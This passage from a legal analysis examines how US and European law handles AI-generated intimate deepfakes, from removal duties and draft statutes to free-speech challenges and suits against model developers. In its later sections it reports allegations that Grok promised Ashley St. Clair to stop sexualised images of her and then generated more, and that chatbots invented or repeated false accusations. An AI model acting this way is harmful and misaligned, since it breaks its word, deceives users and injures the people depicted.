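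It is still unclear whether the office worker can sue over a fake. Besides the arguments from the 2025 Act, the colleague could point out that the 2022 statute protects someone "whose body appears in whole or in part", and that the genitals in his picture belong to nobody. She could reply that her face is part of her body. She could add that both statutes use the term "intimate visual depiction", and that if it excluded invented bodies, the new crime would cover almost no digital forgeries. Her argument is better, but she would have to risk a lawsuit to test it.

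The DEFIANCE bill would settle the question in her favour. The version that the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, now before the rest of the U.S. Congress, would let the depicted person sue anyone who knowingly did any of the following without her consent:

- disclosed an intimate forgery;
- made or possessed one, intending to disclose it;
- asked for one and received it;
- made one, even with no plan to share it, if he knew or recklessly disregarded that making it harmed her or was reasonably likely to.

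In every case the defendant must also have known, or recklessly disregarded, that she did not consent. Because of the last item, courts must consider whether a secret image can harm anyone.

Under the bill, the fixed award would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The victim could instead choose her actual losses plus the defendant's profits, and a court could add punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the image. She would have ten years to sue from when she discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever was later. The bill keeps an exception for commercial pornography, which it defines by federal record-keeping rules for sexual footage. A defendant who put her face into a commercial film might claim that exception, so Congress should limit it to depictions of people who agreed to appear.

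The House has not voted on the bill. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before it breaks in December. The digital rights group supports the bill partly because it considers the text specific enough to avoid censorship.

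### The 48-hour removal duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours after a request to remove an image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them. It had already reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline. It then sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites, which could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. In September, the agency was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and there seems to have been no lawsuit against a platform under the Act by then.

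The FTC evidently thinks the duty covers fakes, though a court does not have to agree. Its advice to victims, published in the Hays Post (2026), includes deepfakes among the images that platforms must remove. Its letters to the nudify sites would also make little sense if the duty excluded fakes, since those sites produce them.

Critics fear that platforms will remove lawful images. President Trump told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". To prove the crime, a prosecutor has to show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the depicted person had not exposed herself in public, but the removal duty has neither condition. Miers adds that a person who requests removal does not have to swear that the request is true, and that the person who posted the image has no chance to object. A platform is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, but it risks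 a penalty for leaving an unlawful one online.

Both supporters and opponents of such laws raise this objection. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of intimate-image abuse, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the Act unfavourably with the copyright takedown system. Under copyright law, the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and false claims can lead to penalties.

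Supporters reply that victims need a nationwide remedy because states struggle to control platforms based elsewhere. Speed also matters, because a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but nobody can recall an intimate image once thousands of people have copied it. And the duty applies only to intimate images, so a platform can lawfully refuse to remove a picture of a clothed politician. These reasons justify fast removal, but not the missing safeguards. Congress could keep the 48-hour limit, let the person who posted the image contest its removal afterwards, and penalise people who knowingly send false requests.

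### Consent to making, sharing and keeping

Suppose the office worker had let a boyfriend generate a nude of her for himself, and he then posted it. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, her consent to the making of the image does not establish consent to its publication, nor would her having sent it to someone herself. The Act defines consent as an affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorisation, free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation and coercion. Under the DEFIANCE bill, consent to the making of a forgery would likewise not establish consent to someone asking for it or possessing it.

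Laws differ on what a defendant must know about consent. The test in English law is whether the defendant reasonably believed that the person consented, so a careless assumption is no defence. Before the 2025 amendments, California applied its "should have known" test only to people who made and disclosed an image. Someone who forwarded an image made by another person was liable only if they knew that the depicted person had not consented. This division is sensible because the maker can ask the depicted person first, while a forwarder may not know who that person is.

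New York requires much stronger proof of consent in lawsuits over sexually explicit fakes. The depicted person must have signed a plain-language agreement that includes a general description of the material. She can usually cancel it within three business days, unless she had at least 72 hours to review it before signing. This protects actors and models from vague contracts but suits couples less well, since few people sign an agreement before making a private picture for a partner.

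The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no rule on withdrawing consent. Miers asks what a filmmaker must do if someone who agreed to appear in an intimate scene objects after the film comes out. The crime depends on whether the person consented when the defendant published the image, so a later change of mind should not make the original release a crime. Posting the scene again after the person objects could be one. Withdrawal is simpler for AI-generated images because each new picture is a separate act. If a model lets a company train software on her face and later withdraws her consent, the law can allow the pictures the company has already made and still stop it from generating more.

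The Act's condition on voluntary exposure may fail to protect people who sell sexual images of themselves, because the phrase "what is depicted" is ambiguous. If it means the scene, every forgery meets the condition, because the scene never happened. If it means the body part, a man who fakes a picture of an OnlyFans performer can argue that she has already shown her breasts for money. Miers warns that the Act might then leave sex workers without protection. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make a condition pointless, which favours the second meaning. A drafter should therefore leave this condition out for fakes, since consent already covers the cases that need protecting.

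Exceptions for public concern raise a similar difficulty. The Supreme Court uses the phrase for speech on political, social or other matters of concern to the community, or on subjects of legitimate news interest. A real sexual image can meet that test. Goldman gives the example of Anthony Weiner, a congressman who sent sexual pictures to women and could have kept lying about it if the women had been unable to show them. A fake is not evidence of what a politician did. *Deepfake Sextortion* recounts how pornographic deepfakes of the politician Cara Hunter circulated during an election campaign in Northern Ireland. The fakes were news, but a newspaper could report on them without printing them. The exception for fakes can therefore be narrow, covering only as much of the image as a report or criticism needs.

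### A definition applied to the test images

A drafter could combine these choices in a short civil statute:

> A person is liable if he makes, asks for or discloses an intimate image of an identifiable person, or threatens to disclose one, without her consent to that act. He must know that the image shows or will show a real person, and must know, or recklessly disregard, that she has not consented. An intimate image is an image made or altered by software. Ignoring any label or context, it must appear to be or to include a photograph or film of her, and must appear to show (a) her genitals, anus, buttocks or, if she is female, her nipples, whether bare, visible through clothing or covered only by underwear; (b) her in a sexual act, or with sexual fluid on her; or (c) more of her body than the photograph it came from, if a reasonable person would regard the change as sexual. He is not liable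 for disclosing as much of an image as he needs to report a wrong, seek help or discuss a matter of public concern.

| Image | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The unlabelled nude | Covered | The colleague disclosed a realistic nude without consent |
| The labelled nude | Covered | The definition ignores labels |
| The unshared nude | Covered | Making the image is enough |
| The bikini edit | Probably covered | Clause (c), if the jury regards the change as sexual |
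| The bribe clip | Not covered | It shows nothing intimate |
| The chance likeness | Not covered at first | The user thinks that the woman is invented |
| The satirical drawing | Not covered | It does not look like a photograph |

Clause (c) carries the most risk. It covers a stranger who publicly edits a woman's photo to undress her. But two juries could disagree about the same edit, such as when a friend puts her in a swimsuit for a holiday joke or a shop's software does so to sell the swimsuit. Requiring a source photograph narrows the clause by excluding pictures generated from text alone. A legislature could also apply clause (c) only in civil lawsuits, so that nobody would go to prison because a jury found an image too suggestive.

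The result for the unshared nude depends on the word "makes". If a legislature agrees with Keren-Paz that private making should be lawful, it can delete "makes" and "asks for", and the colleague will be liable only if he discloses the picture or threatens to. The statute should also say that when a picture resembles a real woman by chance, the user discloses it if he leaves it online after she proves to him that it resembles her.

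## Testing a definition against free speech law

The draft statute makes the colleague liable for the labelled nude, which deceives nobody, and for the unshared nude, which nobody else has seen. An American court could refuse to enforce the statute in either case. Making or sharing a picture generally counts as speech under the First Amendment, so the state has to justify restricting it, even if the picture is cruel and has no obvious value.

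### How American courts review a restriction

A rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. Courts review such rules under strict scrutiny, so the government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work as well. Content-neutral rules, such as a limit on noise at night, face intermediate scrutiny, under which the rule must serve an important interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law on intimate images looks content-based, because a judge has to see what a picture shows to know whether the law applies.

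A few categories of speech have little or no protection, including defamation, fraud, true threats, obscenity and child pornography. Obscenity covers only material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. The Supreme Court held in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974) that nudity alone does not make material obscene, so a fake picture of the office worker just standing naked is probably not obscene.

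Someone who objects to a law can argue that it is unconstitutional as applied to them, or bring a facial challenge, which attacks the law as a whole. In speech cases, a facial challenge succeeds if the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A careless clause about swimwear therefore puts the rest of the statute at risk.

### The footing of each theory

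Defamation is the safest basis for liability, because the Supreme Court has already settled most of what a plaintiff must prove. But defamation is unprotected because it damages reputations, and a falsehood that damages nobody may be protected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), prosecutors charged a California water board member with falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor, and the Court struck down the statute that made such lies a crime. Four justices refused to recognise a general exception for false statements, and noted that laws against lying usually require some further harm, such as fraud. Two more applied a less demanding test and reached the same result.

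A legislature therefore can't ban fake videos of real people just because they are fake. The councillor can still sue over the bribe clip, since it shows him committing a crime and damages his reputation. A law against every deceptive video of a politician would be much harder to defend.

A likeness right is fairly secure when applied to advertisements, which receive less protection than other speech. *Zacchini* extended it to a broadcast of a performer's entire act, but that decision gives little support for applying it to a picture nobody sells. A public figure who sues for emotional distress must satisfy *Falwell*.

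No established category of unprotected speech covers a law that treats the depiction itself as the wrong, and the Supreme Court has made it hard to create one. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the government defended a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty by proposing that courts weigh the value of a type of speech against its harm to society. The Court called this "startling and dangerous" and struck down the ban. If Sobel is right that statutes on fakes punish outrageous depictions, a state will probably have to defend its statute under strict scrutiny.

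### Whether the reasoning on real intimate images carries over

Courts have mostly upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), a man used his former girlfriend's passwords to get into her accounts, found a video of her having sex with someone else, sent it to 44 people and posted it online. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's statute under strict scrutiny. It found that the state had a compelling interest in preventing serious harm to victims, and that the statute was narrow because it defined the images precisely, required intentional sharing, had several exemptions, and applied only if the circumstances gave the person shown a reasonable expectation of privacy.

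The Illinois Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny in *People v. Austin* (2019). Bethany Austin had found nude pictures of a neighbour in messages to her fiancé, which reached her through an account the couple shared. After the engagement ended, she sent out a letter giving her side of the story and enclosed four of the pictures. The majority reasoned that the statute depended on how the sender had obtained the picture and whether the person in it had consented, since anyone could lawfully share the same picture with consent. Two dissenting justices thought the statute was plainly content-based.

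The reasoning in *Austin* does not fit fakes well, because a colleague who alters a staff photograph has not obtained anything private. The office worker's lack of consent would still distinguish an unlawful picture from a lawful one, but the law would require consent only for intimate pictures, and a court would have to look at a picture's content to decide whether it is intimate. A state defending a law on fakes should therefore expect strict scrutiny.

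More of *Casillas* applies to fakes, because the Minnesota court relied heavily on the harm to victims, and people also lose jobs, suffer anxiety and face harassment over fakes. Three women whose pictures the same man had nudified described such harms to Minnesota legislators in February 2026. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), one missed two months of work and went into debt. Another said that whenever she applied for a job, she would have to tell the employer what had happened, because she did not know where the images were.

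The First Amendment protects fiction and satire, even though people don't value them as evidence. This weakens the argument that fakes deserve less protection than real images because a fake is not evidence of anything and the public loses less information if the law suppresses it.

A law on fakes lacks the expectation of privacy that helped keep Minnesota's older statute narrow, so a drafter needs other limits. Requiring realism, identification, knowledge and lack of consent can do much to narrow the law, which is a constitutional reason to keep all four.

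### Morphed images of children

The closest precedents for punishing a depiction come from cases about morphed sexual images of real children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court denied protection to child pornography mainly because making it requires the abuse of a child. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) then struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children, because they could be made without involving any child. The same statute also banned morphed images. The Court said these are closer to the images in *Ferber* in that they affect the interests of real children, but it did not rule on that ban because nobody had challenged it.

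In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld the conviction of Jeffrey Anderson, who had put his 11-year-old half-sister's face on a picture of a woman having sex with a man and sent it to the girl on Facebook. The court would not treat the picture as wholly unprotected speech, because the people having sex were adults and making it had not involved sexually abusing a child. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the girl from psychological harm, and no less restrictive way to do so than stopping Anderson from distributing the picture.

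This helps the office worker in one respect. Anderson's picture recorded nothing that had happened to the girl, and he sent it to someone who knew it was false, but the court still found that the harm to an identifiable person justified punishment. However, courts give unusual weight to protecting children, and nobody knows how much of the reasoning would apply if the person shown were 30. Anderson had also knowingly distributed the picture, so the case offers less support for a law against making one.

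Courts disagree about pictures that stay private, even when the person shown is a child. In *State v. Zidel* (2008), New Hampshire's highest court reversed convictions for possessing pictures that combined the heads of real girls with naked bodies that did not belong to actual children. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit upheld a conviction for possessing morphed pornography of the defendant's grandchildren, and held that such images have no First Amendment protection. If *Zidel* is right, a ban on keeping an unshared fake nude of an adult would be very hard to defend.

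### Rulings on fakes of adults since 2025

Courts have begun to apply statutes on adult fakes, but no appellate court seems to have decided whether the First Amendment permits those statutes. In *Pete v. Cooper*, the Florida case about promoting a deepfake on X, a jury found the defendant liable in December 2025. James Strahler pleaded guilty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so his conviction did not test the Act's constitutionality either.

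Laws on election deepfakes have produced more litigation, with mixed results. Levy and Ortutay (2026) report in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* that a court blocked California's law on free speech grounds, while Minnesota's had so far survived a challenge by Musk's company. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a state legislator also failed to get Minnesota's law suspended, but only because she waited 16 months to ask, which the Eighth Circuit thought undercut her claim of urgency. These cases matter more for the bribe clip than for the nudes, since election laws target deception and political speech.

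### The arguments in X.AI v. Ellison

The most important case on intimate fakes began on 27 July 2026, when xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, over the state's new nudification law. The law makes companies liable if their software lets users make fake nudes from pictures of identifiable people, and sets penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. All but one of the 198 legislators who voted on it supported it. xAI accepted that Minnesota may try to stop people from distributing fake nudes without consent, but argued that the law went much further.

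One dispute is whether the law restricts speech at all. Minnesota argues that the law regulates conduct, the offering of a tool with a particular function, and that a company does not speak when its users make pictures. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites decisions that allowed governments to restrict code for printing guns and software for breaking copyright locks. It adds that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because xAI says it forbids them to nudify real people and has sued some who did. The state repeated both points when it asked the court to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

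The law professor Jeff Kosseff said on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that it is an open question whether the speech rights belong to the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the picture. But Minnesota's argument about conduct is weak. Software that breaks copyright locks works the same way whatever film is on the disc, while an image generator violates Minnesota's law only when its pictures show certain parts of the body. The argument about users is stronger, although a company facing penalties for what its users create has its own interest in contesting the law.

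xAI's main argument is overbreadth. Minnesota borrowed its list of intimate parts from another statute, and the list includes the inner thigh and the breast. It could therefore cover ordinary swimwear and a shirtless man. xAI gave the examples of politicians in a reflecting pool and a boxing ring, and of a male politician as a satirical strongman.

On swimwear, the state replies that a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo has a different interest at stake from someone whom software has stripped down to one. This explains well why the bikini edit is wrong. But it depends on the edit being sexual or degrading, which the statute does not require. The statute would also cover a picture edited to remove a footballer's shirt and show his tattoos.

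A realism test cannot protect labelled satire of politicians without also protecting nudes labelled as fake. The state says the law exempts all parody and satire because it covers only images so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. If the reasonable person considers only the picture, the law covers a photorealistic image of a shirtless senator in a boxing ring, even when the caption makes the joke obvious. If the reasonable person also considers the caption, the law exempts the joke, but it also exempts a nude labelled as fake.

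The state also replies that a satirist can still make the strongman picture in Photoshop, because the law exempts images that depend on a person's own technical or artistic skill. That leaves room for satire, but it fits poorly with the state's emphasis on dignity. A skilfully made nude would humiliate the office worker just as much as an automatically generated one. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to reduce the number of such images, since few people have the skill or patience to make them by hand.

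xAI also objects that the law has no exception for consent. At a hearing on 19 August, its lawyer Robert Dunn said Minnesota would punish the company "for allowing a user to nudify themselves", according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. The state replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can just take one. That is not always true. A woman deciding whether to have breast surgery cannot photograph the result in advance. More importantly, a picture that its subject wanted does not injure her dignity, so banning it does nothing for the interest that the state says it is protecting. This seems to be xAI's best argument, and the easiest one for a legislature to remove.

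xAI also complains that the law makes it liable even if it neither knew of a picture nor could reasonably have prevented it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books without knowing what was in them, because booksellers would then sell only books they had inspected. Similarly, an AI company might refuse many lawful edits to avoid one unlawful one. Minnesota answers that xAI knows what happens on its service, since it reported suspending 50,000 accounts and making 70,000 reports to a child protection body in 2026. Those numbers could help prove that xAI was at fault, but they do not justify penalizing a company that was not. However, the law's penalties are civil, so *Smith* does not settle the question.

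The last dispute is whether laws against distribution would be enough. The state argues that the software injures a person's dignity when it makes the picture, and that it has already disseminated the picture at that point, to the user who asked. The state compares distribution laws to putting out buckets instead of fixing the leak, and says that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. This practical argument is persuasive. The dignity argument is weaker, because the women who testified described what they suffered after they found out about the pictures, and a court may hesitate to call an injury compelling if nobody has felt it yet.

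The US Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August that criticised Minnesota's law but did not take a side on the injunction. It pointed out that the law, unlike federal law, has no limits based on knowledge, consent or public concern.

### The rulings so far

On 31 July, the day before the law took effect, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it. Frank explained in *Order* (2026) that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law to ask for emergency help, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.

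On 4 September Frank also denied a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later repair. The company feared penalties and lost customers, but *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that he found no proof these losses were likely soon, and that xAI had already turned off nudification for users in Minnesota. He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

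xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction that lasts while the appeal goes on, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Carmenaty (2026), in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*.

Judges normally grant such an injunction only if the party asking for it has a good chance of winning and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The Eighth Circuit therefore probably disagreed with Frank about the harm, and may have found some of xAI's free speech arguments convincing. The court did not say in its order which ones. It may have objected to something a legislature could easily fix, such as the missing exception for consent, or to any law that regulates an image generator by what it produces.

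The scope of the pause is also unclear. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI's original motion asked the court to bar enforcement only against xAI. The order may therefore not protect other nudification services.

### The draft statute under strict scrutiny

The draft civil statute avoids several of xAI's objections. It requires a lack of consent and some knowledge that consent was lacking, exempts matters of public concern, and covers an image of a shirtless politician only if a reasonable person would regard the change as sexual. The statute is easiest to defend when applied to the two nudes that the colleague shares. *Casillas* and *Anderson* both support a compelling interest in preventing that kind of harm, and a narrower rule that exempted labelled images would leave much of it in place.

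A legislature that wants its statute to cover labelled images should state that the purpose is to protect dignity and sexual privacy, and should collect evidence to support that purpose. If it says the purpose is to prevent deception, a defendant can argue that requiring a label would do that while restricting speech less.

Clause (c), on the bikini edit, is more open to a constitutional challenge, because people who make lawful pictures could not easily tell where a jury would set the limit. The word "makes" is open to challenge for a different reason. *Zidel* and the dispute over when dignity suffers both leave it unclear whether a state may punish an unshared picture. A drafter can put these two rules in separate sections and state that each stays in force if a court strikes down the other. The main rule on sharing nudes would then not depend on either.

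A photorealistic nude of a national politician, clearly labelled and posted to mock him, is still a hard case. The draft covers it unless the critic needed to show that much to discuss a matter of public concern. A court that follows *Falwell* might think the critic should not have to prove that need. A legislature could reduce this risk by exempting political commentary about public officials, but people who use politics as an excuse to degrade women in office could claim the exemption too.

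### Balancing privacy and expression in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom and every EU member state, protects private life in Article 8 and expression in Article 10, and gives neither priority. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), a case about holiday photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco, the European Court of Human Rights said judges should weigh whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is, how they have behaved towards the press, the publication's content and consequences, and how the photographer obtained the pictures.

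The office worker would have a strong case under this approach. She is a private person, the picture contributes to no debate, and the consequences for her may be severe. The judge would not first have to decide whether fakes belong to an unprotected category or whether the law is content-based. A label would be one consideration among several. But results are harder to predict, because they depend on how a judge weighs the facts of each case.

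The Convention can also require a state to act. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a man had hidden a camera in a bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter. Her mother burned the film before anyone watched it. A Swedish court acquitted him because the offence required that he intended the girl to find out about the filming or did not care whether she did. The European Court held that Sweden had violated Article 8 by giving her no effective remedy. The First Amendment imposes no such duty, so nobody could have used it to sue Minnesota if the state had never passed a law on fakes. *Söderman* concerned a real recording of a child, though, so it does not establish that a state must prohibit an unshared fake of an adult.

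European courts also protect sexual satire. *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) concerned a painting that showed 34 public figures, including Mother Teresa, naked and in sexual positions. The artist had painted the bodies and stuck on faces cut from newspaper photographs. An Austrian politician obtained an order against exhibiting it, and the European Court held by four votes to three that the order violated Article 10. The majority relied partly on the bodies being exaggerated and unrealistic, which made the painting plainly a caricature. If an image generator had made the same scene look like a photograph, that reason would not have applied, and one changed vote would have given the politician the win.

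## Suing a model developer under each theory

The office worker could sue her colleague over the unlabelled nude, but he may have little money, and many victims never find out who made the picture. The company behind the software is easier to find and more able to pay, but it is harder to hold liable because its staff may never have heard of her or seen the picture.

The company's role depends on how the colleague used its model. If he used a hosted service, he uploaded her staff photograph, the company's computers generated the nude, and only he received it. If he used a public account like Grok's, the company's software also posted the image where strangers could see it. If he downloaded an open model and ran it on his own computer, the company received neither the photograph nor the request.

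### Defamation and false light

A hosted service shows the nude only to the colleague, who knows it is fake and does not take it as a statement of fact about the office worker. The company has therefore probably not defamed her by sending it to him, though he defames her when he shares it in the chat. Her claim against the company is stronger if its own account posts the nude, because other people see it there and some may believe it.

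The main American ruling on defamation by an AI system, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), concerned text rather than images. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its summary included an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the suit. The journalist checked the claim and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce such errors showed it had not acted negligently or with actual malice.

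Much of this would not help the developer of an image generator. OpenAI was trying to stop ChatGPT from making things up, but software that undresses a person in a photograph always invents something, so its developer can say only that it tried to prevent this use. Warnings also reach the user and not the people who later see the picture. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a California class action against xAI in which the first plaintiff complains that Grok's edit of her photograph had no label and that more than a hundred people viewed it.

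As a private person, the office worker needs to prove only negligence, and a jury could think it careless to let software post realistic nudes of strangers. A public figure must prove actual malice, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts if nobody at the company looked at the picture. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper's files contradicted an advertisement it had printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove actual malice, because the plaintiff had to show what the people responsible for the advertisement knew. By the same reasoning, a record of the colleague's request on the company's server would not prove that anyone at the company knew about the picture.

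A federal judge in California was less forgiving in *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a case about fraudulent investment ads on Facebook. Meta said that software, not people, had reviewed the ads. The judge answered that Meta had chosen to rely on software and could not claim it had "no idea what was going on". *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the judge never explained when a machine's processing counts as knowledge. The ruling concerned a claim of aiding fraud, so it does not change the test in *Sullivan*.

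A plaintiff who has complained to a developer about a false output can then argue that the developer knew it was false when the model repeated it. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot kept linking him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol after he had told the company that this was false. Meta settled that August, so no court ruled on the argument. Starbuck then sued Google over other invented accusations. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, also sued Google, over a false statement in an AI search summary that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

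A complaint works less well for pictures, because the model makes a new one for each request. If the office worker reports a fake nude of herself, the developer knows about that picture but not about the next one, which another user may request in different words. A court would have to decide whether her complaint about one picture also covers later ones.

If the person depicted proves defamation, a jury may be able to presume damages. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed this for falsehoods on purely private matters, even without proof of actual malice. False light compensates for distress but requires publicity, and a hosted service that returns the picture to one user does not publicize it.

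### Using her face

A likeness claim does not depend on whether the company knew the picture was false. The office worker must show that the company, and not just her colleague, used her face for its own benefit. Companies earn subscription fees from image generators, but they can argue that they sell access to software, not to her face.

Two Facebook cases suggest how courts might treat a claim against a model developer. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal court let a claim proceed by members whose "likes" Facebook had turned into advertisements with their names and pictures. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), a California appeals court rejected a rapper's claim over advertisements that ran beside other people's pages about him, because Facebook had not used his identity in them. An image generator does more than Facebook did in *Cross*, because it produces the picture. But unlike Facebook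 in *Fraley*, its developer did not select the office worker's face to sell anything.

California's statute also requires a knowing use, and as in defamation, it is unclear what a company knows when only its software has handled the photograph. The statute's minimum award is $750 per person, which would total $75 million for a class of 100,000 people.

Liability under New York's section 52-c does not depend on benefit. The section applies to anyone who discloses sexually explicit material when they know, or reasonably should know, that the person depicted did not consent. A company whose account posts nudes of strangers on request, without asking about consent, should know that many of those strangers have not agreed. A hosted service could argue that it disclosed the picture only to the user who made it.

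### Causing her distress

The emotional distress tort is the hardest to use against a developer that has never heard of the plaintiff. In *Christensen v. Superior Court* (1991), a case about mishandled human remains, the California Supreme Court held that the defendant must have directed the outrageous conduct at the plaintiff, or engaged in it in her presence while aware of her. A company that carelessly offers a nudify tool to everyone has not directed its conduct at the office worker.

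Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, may have a stronger claim. Grok told her it would stop producing sexualised images of her. According to the complaint, quoted in Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, the defendants then "retaliated against her" by cutting off her account's income and generating many more images. If she can prove this, she will have shown that xAI knew the images would harm her in particular.

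### Treating the model as a defective product

In a product liability case, the plaintiff challenges the design of the company's product, so it does not matter whether the company knew of her. She also doesn't have to be a customer. In *Codling v. Paglia* (1973), New York's highest court allowed a driver to recover from Chrysler after another person's car swerved into his because of defective steering.

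Under New York law, as Baldocchi describes it, the office worker would have to prove that the design was not reasonably safe and that it was a substantial factor in her injury. The jury would weigh the product's usefulness against its dangers. She could propose a safer design that blocks requests to undress anyone in a photograph who appears to be real. In the California class action, the plaintiffs say that xAI omitted standard safeguards and did not properly test Grok for misuse. They also rely on xAI's published instructions to Grok, which included "no restrictions on adult sexual content". Two state attorneys general have made a related allegation, that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

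Other kinds of product claim fit less well. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked wheel on one car. A model that undresses people in images because nothing stops it has no such defect. A failure-to-warn claim also fits poorly, because the colleague already knows what the tool does and warning him would not protect the office worker.

She would first have to persuade the court that the software is a product. The most useful precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot, killed himself. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

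The exclusion for ideas has a long history. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to treat the book's contents as a product. A developer could similarly argue that the office worker objects to what a picture shows, which isn't a product either. She would do better to object to the lack of a safeguard, because the model lacked it before her colleague asked for anything.

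The nature of her injury is probably a bigger obstacle. Courts usually limit product liability to bodily injury and property damage, and Garcia's case involved her son's death. Humiliation alone may not be enough, although distress that makes someone physically ill might be. A legislature that wants to rely on product liability for these images should therefore state that distress and loss of dignity count as injury.

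If the colleague used a downloaded model, the developer can also argue that his changes to the model caused the harm. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the manufacturer of a moulding machine was not liable for a worker's injury because the factory owner had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. In *Hoover v. New Holland* (2014), however, the same court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer of a digging machine whose owner had removed a worn-out plastic shield, because the jury could find that the shield was not durable enough.

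Both cases have close parallels in open models. If a developer releases a model whose filter anyone can switch off by editing a little code, the filter resembles the flimsy shield. A user who trains the model further on pictures of one woman changes it much more, as the factory owner changed the machine. The person who publishes that variant is a better defendant than the original developer, because he knows whom it depicts.

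The table shows how the claims compare before Section 230 is taken into account.

| Claim | Hosted service | Public account | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Weak, because only the user receives the picture | Possible, if viewers believe it and the company was careless | Fails, because the developer publishes no picture |
| False light | Fails, for lack of publicity | Possible, if the company knew or was reckless | Fails |
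| Use of likeness | Possible, if fees count as a benefit from her face | The same, with section 52-c as an alternative in New York | Very weak, because the developer never handles her photograph |
| Emotional distress | Weak, unless the company knew of her | The same | Fails |
| Product liability | Possible, if her injury qualifies | The same, with more people likely to see the picture | Weaker, especially if the user changed the model |

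### How Section 230 works

Even a plaintiff with a good claim may lose because of Section 230, which protects a defendant if three conditions are met. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which a hosted AI service almost certainly is. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information. That information must come from "another information content provider", in the words quoted by Reason, a libertarian magazine.

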